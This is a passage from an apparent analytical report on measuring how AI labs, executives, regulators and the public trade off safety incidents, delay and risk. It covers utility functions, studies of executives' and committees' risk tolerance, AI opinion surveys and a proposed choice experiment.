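Plans C and D both average five incidents, with a variance of four. A prudent lab should choose D, because C has the longer tail of bad outcomes. The utility function 1 − (x/10)², which represented a risk-averse lab at the start, gives both plans 0.71, so that lab is indifferent between them despite C's longer tail. The chief executive's exponential curve gives C about 0.627 and D about 0.634, which implies that she is prudent. But she never answered a question about prudence, so asking her to choose directly between C and D would be a better test.

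The evidence on cross-prudence, which involves two attributes, is harder to use. Attema and colleagues report that 63% of subjects were cross-prudent about wealth when facing gains, meaning that they could better bear a gamble on longevity if they were richer. But the accepted manuscript gives the percentages of cross-prudent answers to the three questions as 46%, 36% and 38%, which would mean that most answers were not cross-prudent. The manuscript's average of 1.81 cross-prudent choices out of three matches those percentages only if the percentages count the answers that were not cross-prudent. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a lab is cross-prudent.

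### What carries over to a lab

On average, people preferred mixed gambles over petrol and beef, payments at two dates, aid outcomes, and gains in wealth and longevity. Researchers found this using prices, direct choices and lists, with both real and hypothetical stakes. These results are enough to reject additivity as a default, but not to assume that a lab is correlation-averse, because the effect reversed for losses and many students showed no such preference.

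The small stakes also limit how far these results apply to labs. A student who gets €5 twice has lost nothing that matters, whereas a lab that suffers both a serious incident and a year's delay might go bankrupt. That danger could make the lab more correlation-averse than any student, or correlation-loving if it is already close to bankruptcy and only a safe and timely launch can save it. An analyst can't tell which applies from an η of 0.32 estimated for Danish households, so that value should not go into a lab's utility function.

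The designs of the Danish experiments are more applicable to AI labs than the estimates are. An analyst can replace the Danish tasks with gambles on incidents alone, sure trade-offs between incidents and delay, and gambles on both, then use the answers to separate the lab's dislike of harm from its dislike of gambling and of correlated harm. The list for the last task needs small steps. In the version with the largest payment, 3,850 kroner, the main Danish estimates imply a switch at about 58%, which is less than one step from the neutral answer of 50%. A ten-row list can reveal a difference that small when hundreds of people answer it, but not when a single executive does.

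### An experiment with safety grants

The aid design could also become an experiment with real safety grants. A funder could offer to pay for security audits of widely used software, with contracts that fix the number of audits and the completion date. Participants would choose between these options:

- a coin toss between 40 audits in seven months and ten audits in one month;
- a gamble between 40 audits in one month and ten audits in seven months, with odds that change from row to row.

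The funder would pick one decision at random, run the chosen lottery, and pay for the resulting contract. The probabilities would be exact, and the choice would have real consequences for other people.

If these are the best and worst levels, a person with an additive utility function should switch to the second option when the chance of the best result reaches 50%, whatever weights they give to audits and speed. Someone with the established company's scaling constants would switch at 60%, and someone with the start-up's at 35%. Spacing the rows two percentage points apart between 40% and 60% would show smaller differences. Participants would also answer questions about audits alone, time alone, and riskless trade-offs between the two.

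Half the participants should see the contracts described as improvements on ten audits in seven months, and the other half should see them described as shortfalls from 40 audits in one month. Because both groups would see the same contracts, this would test the effect of wording more cleanly than comparing different gains and losses. The experiment could also separately assign participants at random to spend either the funder's money or a bonus they could otherwise keep. Including choices between two grants, with no option to keep the money, would help detect the excuses that Exley found.

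An experiment would need about 100 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 64% majority from an even split in a single choice. Ebert and van de Kuilen's later paper reported a majority of that size. A large lab could recruit enough employees, but not enough directors, so the experiment would measure staff attitudes rather than the board's policy.

Audits are also only a means to safety. A participant might want them quickly because a late audit would miss the next model launch. Audits and speed would then be complements because speed makes audits more effective, whatever the participant's attitude to risk. The organisers should therefore ask participants beforehand how many incidents they expect each contract to prevent. They could then compare participants with similar forecasts, because differences in their choices are more likely to reflect different attitudes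 to risk.

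## Studies of executives, officials and committees

The proposed experiment with safety grants would not reach a lab's directors, but researchers in other fields have used interviews, past decisions and experiments to study senior people and the bodies they run. Most of this work concerns money, and none of the studies below measured an AI lab or regulator.

### Executives' utility curves

In the 1960s, Ralph Swalm used managers' answers about gambles to draw their utility curves. Smith cites his work, along with a 1968 study by Carl Spetzler, as evidence that attitudes to risk vary considerably between managers of the same firm. One manager might therefore reject an investment that a colleague would accept. Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger re-examined Swalm's study and four others in 1979. Harvey, in *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, lists these five studies and notes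 that most people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, instead asked top executives about gambles the whole company might take. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) reproduces Howard's figures for three oil and chemical companies from the mid-1970s. R is the company's risk tolerance coefficient, so a higher R means less aversion to gambles. Book value is the value of the shareholders' stake according to the company's accounts, and market value is the total price of its shares.

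| $ millions | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 150 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Book value | 1,000 | 6,500 | 12,000 |
| Market value | 940 | 4,600 | 9,900 |
| R as a share of book value | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| R as a share of market value | 16% | 22% | 20% |

Howard suggested one-sixth of a company's book value as a starting estimate of its risk tolerance, R, and two of his associates suggested one-fifth of its market value. The two rules agreed at the time because the companies' shares were worth less than their book value. When Bickel applied them to ExxonMobil's 2005 figures, the first gave $18.5 billion and the second $70.4 billion. A third rule, which other researchers drew from interviews about oil exploration units, sets R at a quarter of the unit's annual budget. That gives only $241 million, although a unit might reasonably be more cautious than the company that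 owns it.

These rules would be even less reliable for an AI lab whose market value is many times its book value. They also describe gambles with money, so they can't show how many incidents a lab would risk to avoid a delay.

Executives may be too cautious even about money. *Managerial Risk-Taking* (Walls and Eggert, 1997) surveyed the chief executives of mining companies and found them "overwhelmingly risk averse" about investments. But Smith calculates that large companies with diversified shareholders should have far larger risk-tolerance coefficients than Howard's rules imply.

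### Inferring a coefficient from a past investment

An analyst can also work backwards from what a company paid for a gamble. Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, gives the example of a well with a 40% chance of gaining $50 million and a 60% chance of losing $10 million. The average result is a gain of $14 million. Suppose a company would pay at most $5 million for the right to drill, so that $5 million is its certainty equivalent. If its utility function is −e^(−x/R), with amounts in millions of dollars, then

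5 = −R · ln(0.4e^(−50/R) + 0.6e^(10/R)).

Trial and error gives R ≈ 41, so the coefficient is about $41 million. But this assumes that the company put the chance of success at 40%, and other beliefs could explain the same price.

| Company's estimate of the chance of success | Average result | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $25 million |
| 40% | $14 million | $41 million |
| 30% | $8 million | $117 million |
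| 25% | $5 million | Infinite (risk-neutral) |

An outsider who wrongly assumed 40% could therefore mistake a pessimistic company for a risk-averse one. The estimated coefficient can also be too low, because a company that paid $5 million might have been willing to pay $8 million.

Walls applied the method to the 50 largest US oil companies from 1983 to 2002. Their public reports don't describe individual projects, so he reconstructed typical ones from data such as budgets, drilling success rates and additions to oil reserves. He used the means and variances of these projects instead of their full range of outcomes. For the well above, the usual formula of this kind is

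R ≈ variance / [2 · (mean − price)] = 864 / [2 · (14 − 5)] = 48,

which is fairly close to 41. The uncertainty about what the companies believed matters much more than this approximation.

The average coefficient was $15.4 million for projects in the United States and $26.0 million for projects abroad. Chevron's averages were $5 million and $29 million. It would be odd for a company to be nearly six times as tolerant of risk abroad, since a dollar lost there costs its shareholders as much as a dollar lost at home. Walls acknowledges that the method produces some of the difference. Foreign projects tend to be larger and riskier, so a company that invests in them appears more tolerant of risk. The estimates therefore partly reflect which projects were available.

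*Risk Propensity and Firm Performance* (Walls and Dyer, 1996) introduced a way to compare companies of different sizes, by dividing each company's risk tolerance, R, by the R predicted for its size. According to Bickel, Walls and Dyer expected R to grow more slowly than the company, whereas Howard's rules make R a fixed fraction of company size. In 2000, the ratio was 0.65 for Chevron and 2.93 for Conoco, so Conoco took much more risk for its size.

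Bolder companies also earned more. The average return on exploration and production assets was 8.2% when the ratio was above 2.5, and 2.5% when it was 0.5 or below. Walls concludes that very cautious companies were giving up profit. The pattern could also arise because profitable companies were able to bear more risk, or because bold companies that lost heavily dropped out of the top 50. Even if boldness raised profits, a lab could not infer that it should take more risks with safety, because profits leave out most of the harm to other people.

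### How managers understand risk

A coefficient can summarise a manager's choices without describing how she made them. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared decision theory with studies of real managers. It found that managers respond little to probability estimates, are strongly affected by performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Shapira's *Risk Taking* reports a survey of 700 managers. Executives imagined possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and they strongly wanted to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results.

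An interviewer can test whether an executive is taking probabilities into account by changing only the probabilities. The chief executive in the earlier interview judged a 50% chance of ten incidents, and otherwise none, to be as bad as 6.5 certain incidents. If the interviewer lowers the chance to 20%, her utility curve implies an answer of about 3.3. If she still says six, she is probably reacting to the thought of ten incidents and ignoring how likely they are. Her curve would then be a poor guide to decisions about rare disasters.

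Targets can also change how much risk an executive will accept. An executive who has promised investors a launch by June might refuse a safety gamble while the project is on schedule, then accept it once the project is late. A smooth utility curve for delay would not show this change, so the interviewer should ask about any promised dates and include questions about launches before and after them.

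Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1984), in *Multiattribute Risky Choice Behavior*, provide the most direct evidence on managers and gambles over several attributes. They studied how 128 managers "edit", or simplify, such gambles before choosing, and found that the managers appeared to violate attribute independence. Fischer and colleagues described these same managers as correlation-averse for gains but correlation-loving for losses. The Dutch university subjects showed the same reversal when considering wealth and longevity, so management experience does not seem to remove it.

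Each executive also probably has several attitudes to risk rather than one general attitude. *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* describes a study of more than 500 top executives that used 13 measures of risk-taking, drawn from theory, real situations and stated attitudes. Grouping the measures that varied together still left seven groups. An executive's score on a test about investments may therefore be a poor predictor of how she would handle a dangerous model.

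### Inferring a public agency's preferences

Daniel McFadden developed a method for inferring a public agency's priorities from its decisions. He set out the theory in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975) and applied it to freeway routes chosen by the California Division of Highways in a second paper of the same title (1976). He looked for a rule that would lead to the agency's choices, whether or not any official followed it. For example, if the agency picks a route that costs $10 million more than another but spares 100 homes, and nothing else differs, it acts as if sparing a home is worth at least $100,000. Its other choices can narrow the range of possible values. McFadden also tested for political influence.

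These values describe trade-offs between outcomes. To learn about the agency's attitude to risk, an analyst would need data on its choices between routes that differed in uncertainty, along with its own forecasts.

Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied clean-up decisions at 130 hazardous waste sites under Superfund, a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The risk level regulators aimed for depended largely on political factors and on biases in how they perceived risk. For example, they did not distinguish between risks to people who lived near a site and risks to people who might live there one day.

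The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* summarises the same researchers' work on 150 sites. Clean-up would prevent some cancer at 145 of them, and at 101 of those it cost more than $100 million per case prevented. The managers who compared nuclear waste sites for the Energy Department were willing to pay $4 million to prevent one death among the public, so the EPA might seem at least 25 times as cautious.

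But the price per case does not reveal the EPA's attitude to risk. Suppose a clean-up costs $20 million and is estimated to prevent 0.1 cases, which works out to $200 million per case. An agency that values preventing a case at $200 million would approve it. So would an agency that values preventing a case at $4 million but believes the danger is 50 times greater than estimated, and neither has to be risk-averse. A third agency might approve it because the law left no choice, since a 1986 law required permanent clean-ups. Hamilton and Viscusi, in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, attribute the programme's problems partly to the law and partly to how regulators carried it out. Anyone studying an AI regulator's past decisions should therefore start with those where the law left it a choice.

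### Experiments with politicians and climate negotiators

Researchers can control the odds and rewards in an experiment. *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* reports one that Berger and Bosetti ran at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. According to the summary *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022), they collected data from 80 policymakers and ran another experiment with 189 university students. The policymakers faced urns of red and black balls, and each urn had a different kind of uncertainty about its contents.

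The policymakers generally showed ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose experts agree that one AI model has a 2% chance of causing an incident, while their estimates for another range from 0% to 4% and average 2%. An ambiguity-averse official would prefer to approve the first model. The policymakers' country and skill with numbers affected their attitude to compound risks, in which one chance event sets the odds of another, but not their attitude to ambiguity. Technical training might therefore help an AI regulator's staff calculate odds without making them more comfortable with unknown odds.

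In *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, Todesco describes the participants as negotiators, researchers, journalists and business representatives from 52 countries. The results are therefore better evidence about people involved in climate policy than about officials with the power to decide.

Experiments with elected politicians have found the same biases as in other people, though sometimes weaker. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament hypothetical political decisions and standard gambles with real rewards. The politicians departed from expected utility theory as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* also found that politicians violated expected utility theory, but were less risk-averse than students about gains and less risk-seeking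 about losses. *In a league of their own* compares Dutch local politicians with students and reports little difference except in specific circumstances.

Linde and Vis also found that votes seemed to matter more than policy when politicians judged whether an outcome was a gain or a loss. A minister might therefore see a safe but unpopular delay as a loss and gamble to avoid it. Agency officials don't stand for election, so they might compare outcomes with something else, such as last year's number of incidents. An interviewer should ask what the official considers normal before describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.

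### Committees and their members

Boards and commissions make many important decisions, and a group may be more or less cautious than its members. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, compared how much individuals and three-person groups would pay for lotteries. Groups generally varied less than individuals, and on average they were more risk-averse than individuals in high-risk situations. Results vary across experiments, however, and *Individual and group preferences over risk* cites one that found no significant difference. That paper also notes that most studies used groups of three, and its own experiment tested the effect of group size with 300 students.

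Voting rules may matter as much as group size. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, recorded people's own decisions and their group's to see which members had influence. Some decisions were about lotteries and others about how generously to repay a gift. When repaying gifts, groups that voted publicly without discussion made about the same choices as their median member.

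If a board of five decided about risk by majority vote, it could ignore how strongly a minority felt. Suppose three directors consider a coin toss between no incidents and seven as bad as three certain incidents, and the other two consider it as bad as five. A majority vote puts the board's certainty equivalent at three, while the average is 3.8. If the two cautious directors raise their answers to six, the average rises to 4.2 but the vote still gives three. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities would take the stronger caution into account.

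Discussion can help a group avoid mistakes. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) compared majority and unanimity rules on Allais's gambles and on choices where one option was plainly better. Voting alone made choices more rational only sometimes. Discussion did so whenever it had an effect, but it had an effect only on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer. Discussion could therefore help a board notice that it has misread a gamble, but it may not settle how much risk the board should take.

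Student groups also lack a chief executive who can promote or dismiss the other members. A lab's staff might agree with their boss because of that power, so an analyst should collect written answers before the meeting and compare them with the group's decision.

### Person, incentives or organisation

An executive's answers may reflect her own temperament, how the company rewards her, or the company's situation. Swalm's managers had different risk attitudes despite working at the same firm, which suggests that the individual matters, but they may also have had different jobs. In *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Walls surveyed 39 staff and supervisors at BP Exploration to study conflicts between individual attitudes and company policy. He notes that earlier research typically found lower-level managers more risk-averse than top managers.

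Pay could explain some of the caution. Bickel cites a 1995 study in which chief executives with more of their wealth in the company were more likely to buy other businesses to reduce the company's risk. The company's own finances explain much less. In Bickel's model, a company has an average value of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and has a 1.5% chance of financial distress, which happens if its value falls below its debt of 0.35. If distress would cost a tenth of the company's average value, his formula gives an R of about 11 times that value, whereas Howard's executives gave answers of about a fifth of market value. Bickel finds that conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders explain more of the gap, but not all of it.

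He regards a company's utility function as a shortcut for costs that an analyst has left out. Using one can therefore lead to double-counting. If a lab executive dislikes gambles on incidents because they might bankrupt the lab, an analyst who also lists bankruptcy as a separate cost has counted it twice.

Pablo (1999), in *Managerial risk interpretations*, asked 61 oil and gas managers, 66 bankers and 28 software managers what risk meant to them, and each industry emphasised different things. Using an oil company's coefficient for an AI lab would therefore be unwise. The reversal between gains and losses is more likely to carry over, because it has appeared among managers as well as students.

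To separate the causes of an AI lab executive's caution, an interviewer could repeat the question about a toss between none and ten incidents, asking her first to suppose that her pay and job were safe whatever happened, and then that the lab had enough cash to survive any result. If her answer falls from 6.5 to 5.5 incidents when her pay and job are safe, her incentives explain part of her caution. If it falls only when the lab has more cash, the lab's finances are the more likely cause. Her colleagues should answer the same questions, since any differences that remain when everyone's job and the lab's survival are secure probably reflect individual preferences. People may not know how a change in pay would affect them, so if the lab later changes its bonus scheme, the analyst should repeat the interview and compare the answers.

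## Surveys on AI: what people say they would trade for safety

Interviews can help explain an executive's caution, but each covers only one person, while surveys can reach thousands. Several recent surveys include questions about AI, and in most of them respondents choose which of two goals matters more. To measure attitudes to risk, a survey also has to specify how much harm, delay or cost is at stake and how likely each outcome is.

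### Safety or innovation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Here the options were proposals for regulating AI, and they differed in three ways:

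- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

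The main results are marginal means. The marginal mean for safety is the share of safety proposals that respondents chose, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that did not affect their choices would have a marginal mean of 50%. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

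The 12-point difference understates how often people chose safety when it competed with innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could choose between them only on their other features. These pairs pull the marginal means towards 50%. For the overall figure to be 56%, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time in the other 57% of pairs.

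This is a clear majority, but many respondents seem to have chosen casually. They picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so position mattered about as much as safety did. The order was random, so this doesn't bias the comparison. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar, if anything slightly stronger, among those who passed.

The experiment involved no gamble and did not specify how much safety was on offer, so it shows what respondents prioritised, not their attitude to risk. One respondent might imagine a short delay that prevents thousands of deaths, while another might imagine slowing medical research to make hiring software slightly fairer. Both could choose safety and still disagree about every real programme. Beliefs also affect the answers. Respondents who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, as one would expect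 even if everyone had the same values.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found little interaction between the features, so safety was about as attractive when governments wrote the rules as when firms did. This resembles additive independence, but testing for that would require asking respondents to choose between gambles.

The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among elites than among other respondents. The 1,632 elite respondents had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. They preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than others did, so the smaller gap wasn't simply a result of careless answers. But nationality may explain part of it, because high incomes and high education were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples, where the preference for safety was weakest. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.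 It gives a reason to suspect that lab executives care less about safety than the public does, but managers in other industries, such as banking or health care, are poor proxies for the heads of AI labs.

Ordinary polls have the same limitation. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% also said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Someone willing to wait a week for safer AI would probably answer all these questions the same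 way as someone willing to wait ten years.

### Ten years, fifty years and a 1% risk

An Australian survey came closer to measuring a trade-off by stating amounts. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which had 933 respondents:

- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
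- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

People with ordinary utility functions could have given all these answers. Let a catastrophe have utility 0, and let a future with no catastrophe and all the benefits of AI on time have utility 1. If the benefits never arrive, utility falls by b. Suppose the benefits are those in the third question, and people discount them by 3% per year of delay. A ten-year delay then lowers utility by 26% of b, and a 50-year delay lowers it by 77% of b.

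A respondent should accept the ten-year delay if

0.995 · (1 − 0.26b) > 0.95,

which means that b is below about 0.18. The same calculation for 50 years gives a limit of about 0.06. She should refuse the 1% risk if 1 − b is above 0.99, so b has to be below 0.01.

| Value of AI's benefits (b) | Accepts 10 years | Accepts 50 years | Accepts the 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Yes | Yes | No |
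| 0.01 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.06 to 0.18 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 0.18 | No | No | Yes |

The survey results fit this table if half the respondents belong in the first row, more than half in the first two and 80% in the first three. No single b fits every respondent, but people can disagree about the value of AI without being inconsistent.

However, totals are a weak test of consistency. Suppose 55% accepted the 50-year delay. They might overlap with the 50% who refused the 1% risk by as little as 5% of the sample. In that case, 45% of the sample would have refused to accept a 1% risk in exchange for AI's benefits, but also refused to wait 50 years for those benefits to avoid a much larger risk. Under the assumptions above, no value of b is consistent with both refusals. Analysts need each person's answers to rule out this inconsistency.

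### When the length of the delay makes little difference

If nearly as many people accept a 50-year delay as a ten-year one, they may value the benefits of AI so little that even the longer delay is worth it, or they may be expressing approval of safety without paying attention to the number. Noetel reports only that a majority accepted 50 years. A fall in acceptance from 80% to 55% would show that many respondents noticed the difference, while a fall to 78% would suggest that few did.

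The explanation matters when using the answers to estimate how bad people consider each year of delay. Accepting a delay of either length implies that the person considers it at most 4.5% as bad as a catastrophe. That upper limit is 0.45% per year for someone asked about ten years, and 0.09% for someone asked about 50. If people ignore the length of the delay, an analyst could get almost any yearly figure by changing the number of years in the question. The utility curve would drop as soon as there is any delay and then stay flat, so it would be unwise to use it to choose between a delay of four months and one of twelve.

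A better test would also vary how much the delay reduces the risk. One group could consider a 50-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another could consider a 50-year delay that cuts it only to 4.9%. The second delay would be worthwhile only if b were below about 0.0014, a limit roughly 40 times lower than for the first. If about as many people accepted the second delay as the first, the survey would be measuring how much they like the idea of safety.

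### What refusing a 1% risk implies

The refusals are surprisingly cautious by the standards of Jones's growth model, in which halving the death rate could justify a 25% risk of extinction. Consider a respondent who expects to live another 40 years, values each year equally and cares only about her own life. If a catastrophe would kill her immediately, she should accept any risk p for which

(1 − p) · 60 > 40.

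She should therefore accept any risk up to 33%. But half the Australians refused a 1% risk, even when the offer included an end to climate change as well as the 20 extra years.

Respondents who refused may have been thinking about other people and future generations, or regarded extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths. These concerns belong in a utility function. Respondents may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, which is a belief rather than a preference. The question also compared a small risk with apparently no risk. If a 1% chance feels like 4%, as Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply, a refusal shows only that b is below 0.04, not that it is below 0.01. The question about delay avoids the comparison with certainty because some risk remains either way.

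Respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. A disaster that kills a million people would leave almost everyone in Australia alive, so refusing a 1% chance of it would show much more caution than refusing a 1% chance of extinction.

Even perfectly consistent answers would leave most of a respondent's risk attitude unknown. They show how bad she considers a catastrophe compared with losing the benefits of AI, much as the chief executive's scaling constants compare incidents with delay. They don't show whether she would prefer 5,000 certain deaths to an even chance of none or 10,000, or cares whether a catastrophe and a delay occur together.

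Another result from the survey shows that people's stated safety standards are a poor guide to the trade-offs they would accept. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, then at least 44% of respondents both expect aviation-level safety and would accept a one-off risk 300,000 times that of a flight. They may think that AI should normally be very safe but that solving a problem as big as climate change is worth an exception.

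### Surveys of belief

Expert surveys mostly supply the probabilities an analyst needs to forecast a programme's results. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about two scenarios for the five years to 2030. The experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments do no more about AI risks than they do now. If organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts, the experts think only five risks would stay above 10%.

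This comparison is useful because it estimates how much those efforts would improve safety. But the experts did not say what delay or cost they would accept for that improvement. The definition of catastrophe also combines very different outcomes. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An analyst would need a separate probability for each outcome to calculate expected utility.

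Other surveys use different thresholds for harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 70%, and the general public said 35%. Experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. They put it at 10% if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and 2% if it is slow.

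The public strongly supports slowing down, even though it gives a lower estimate of a harmful event than experts do. If people wanted caution only because they thought harm very likely, experts should want even more of it. The public may consider the same harms worse, expect fewer benefits or trust companies less. But the surveys used different samples and asked about different things, so this comparison is only a reason to measure beliefs and preferences in the same people.

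AI researchers seem to expect more benefit from AI than the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compared 4,260 AI researchers, surveyed in mid-2024, with members of the British public surveyed in 2023. Of the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or equalled the risks, compared with 57% of the public. More than a third of the public expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of researchers did. Yet both groups put the same three harms at the top of their lists: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

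A person who says that the benefits outweigh the risks has already combined probabilities with values, so the answer can't separate them. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but someone could worry more about cybercrime because it is happening now and still be willing to give up a great deal to prevent extinction. The sample is also limited, since only about 4% of the 99,516 invitations led to a usable response and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI has advanced a great deal since mid-2024, which may have changed their views.

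### Asking the people who decide

Members of the Delphi panel, who included policymakers from national governments and staff from AI safety institutes in the UK and South Korea, were asked what they expected to happen, not what they would give up to prevent it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% would put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Each member could decide what counts as acceptable, so even a researcher willing to take large risks could agree.

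Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, deal with which thresholds should trigger further risk assessment or safety measures, a question closer to a regulator's work. Like any acceptable-risk level, a preferred threshold doesn't reveal a risk attitude, but an interviewer could learn more by asking what would make the respondent change it. For example, the interviewer could ask an official who wants a risk limit of 1% whether she would keep it if meeting it took another year, or another five. The delay at which she would accept 2% shows how she trades the additional risk against time.

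A single answer of this kind still wouldn't separate a respondent's aversion to large harms from her attitude to correlation. A survey needs many such choices, in which the size of the harm and the degree of correlation vary independently.

### A choice survey that would measure risk attitude

A discrete choice experiment presents people with a series of choices and estimates a utility function from their answers. Conjoint experiments like Lundgren and Tallberg's are closely related, but this one would describe outcomes and their probabilities instead of policy goals. Each card would show two safety programmes, such as these:

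| What could happen | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents, no delay | 35% | 50% |
| No incidents, 12-month delay | 35% | 20% |
| 10 incidents, no delay | 25% | 10% |
| 10 incidents, 12-month delay | 5% | 20% |
| Cost | $50 million | $50 million |

Both programmes have a 30% chance of ten incidents and a 40% chance of a twelve-month delay. They differ only in how likely the incidents and the delay are to occur together, so someone with an additive utility function should be indifferent between them.

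Let p be the chance of ten incidents, q the chance of a twelve-month delay, and j the chance of both. The chance of incidents alone is then p − j, of delay alone q − j, and of neither 1 − p − q + j. The designer can therefore vary j on some cards while holding p and q fixed, and vary p or q on others. Here j could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and it would be 12% if incidents and delay were independent.

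With k₁ and k₂ as the scaling constants for incidents and delay, a programme that costs C million dollars has an expected utility of

V = 1 − (1 − k₂)p − (1 − k₁)q + (1 − k₁ − k₂)j − βC,

where β is the utility lost for each million dollars. The term with j measures correlation aversion directly. Its coefficient, 1 − k₁ − k₂, has the same sign as the interaction constant K, so it is negative for a correlation-averse person.

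People don't always choose the option with the higher expected utility. The logit formula allows for this by making the better option more likely without making it certain:

probability of choosing programme 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V₁ − V₂))).

The number λ measures how consistently people choose. At zero, they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the better programme. The analyst finds the values of k₁, k₂, β and λ that make the observed answers most likely.

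Take the established company and the start-up from earlier, and suppose that λ is 20 for both. Leaving out the cost, which is the same for both programmes, the formulas give:

| | Established company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ and k₂ | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Coefficient on j | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility of programme 1 | 0.72 | 0.575 |
| Expected utility of programme 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
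| Chance of choosing programme 1 | 65% | 29% |

Researchers could measure this attitude in money by varying the costs on the cards. If each additional $10 million in cost lowers the company's utility by 0.005, the company should be willing to pay up to $60 million more for programme 1 than for the other programme, even though both have the same chances of incidents and delay.

### Checks to include in the survey

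The cards so far use only zero or ten incidents, so they can't show the shape of the utility curve between those points. Some cards should therefore compare five incidents for certain with an even chance of zero or ten, and others should do the same for delay. The chief executive's utility for five incidents is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral person.

Other cards should use much smaller probabilities. If people care more about a rise from 1% to 2% than one from 30% to 31%, an analyst who ignored this would overestimate how bad they think incidents are.

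The cards should define a serious incident and avoid words such as "safe" and "catastrophic", which might lead respondents to express approval instead of comparing the programmes. Respondents also need to accept the stated probabilities. The survey can ask afterwards whether they did and what they think the real probabilities are, to separate their beliefs from their preferences. One card should include a programme that is better in every way, to catch people who aren't paying attention. Another should repeat an earlier choice with the programmes in the opposite order. Since Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents favoured whichever proposal came first, the formula should include a constant for position.

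The same cards could go to citizens, lab staff and regulators, but comparing the raw percentages would be misleading. If citizens had the established company's utility function but rushed through the survey, with a λ of 5, only 54% would choose programme 1. Their haste would make them seem less correlation-averse than the company. Comparing the scaling constants would be fairer, because the model estimates consistency separately. The survey could then show how far officials' preferences differ from the public's, though not whether officials should follow the public.

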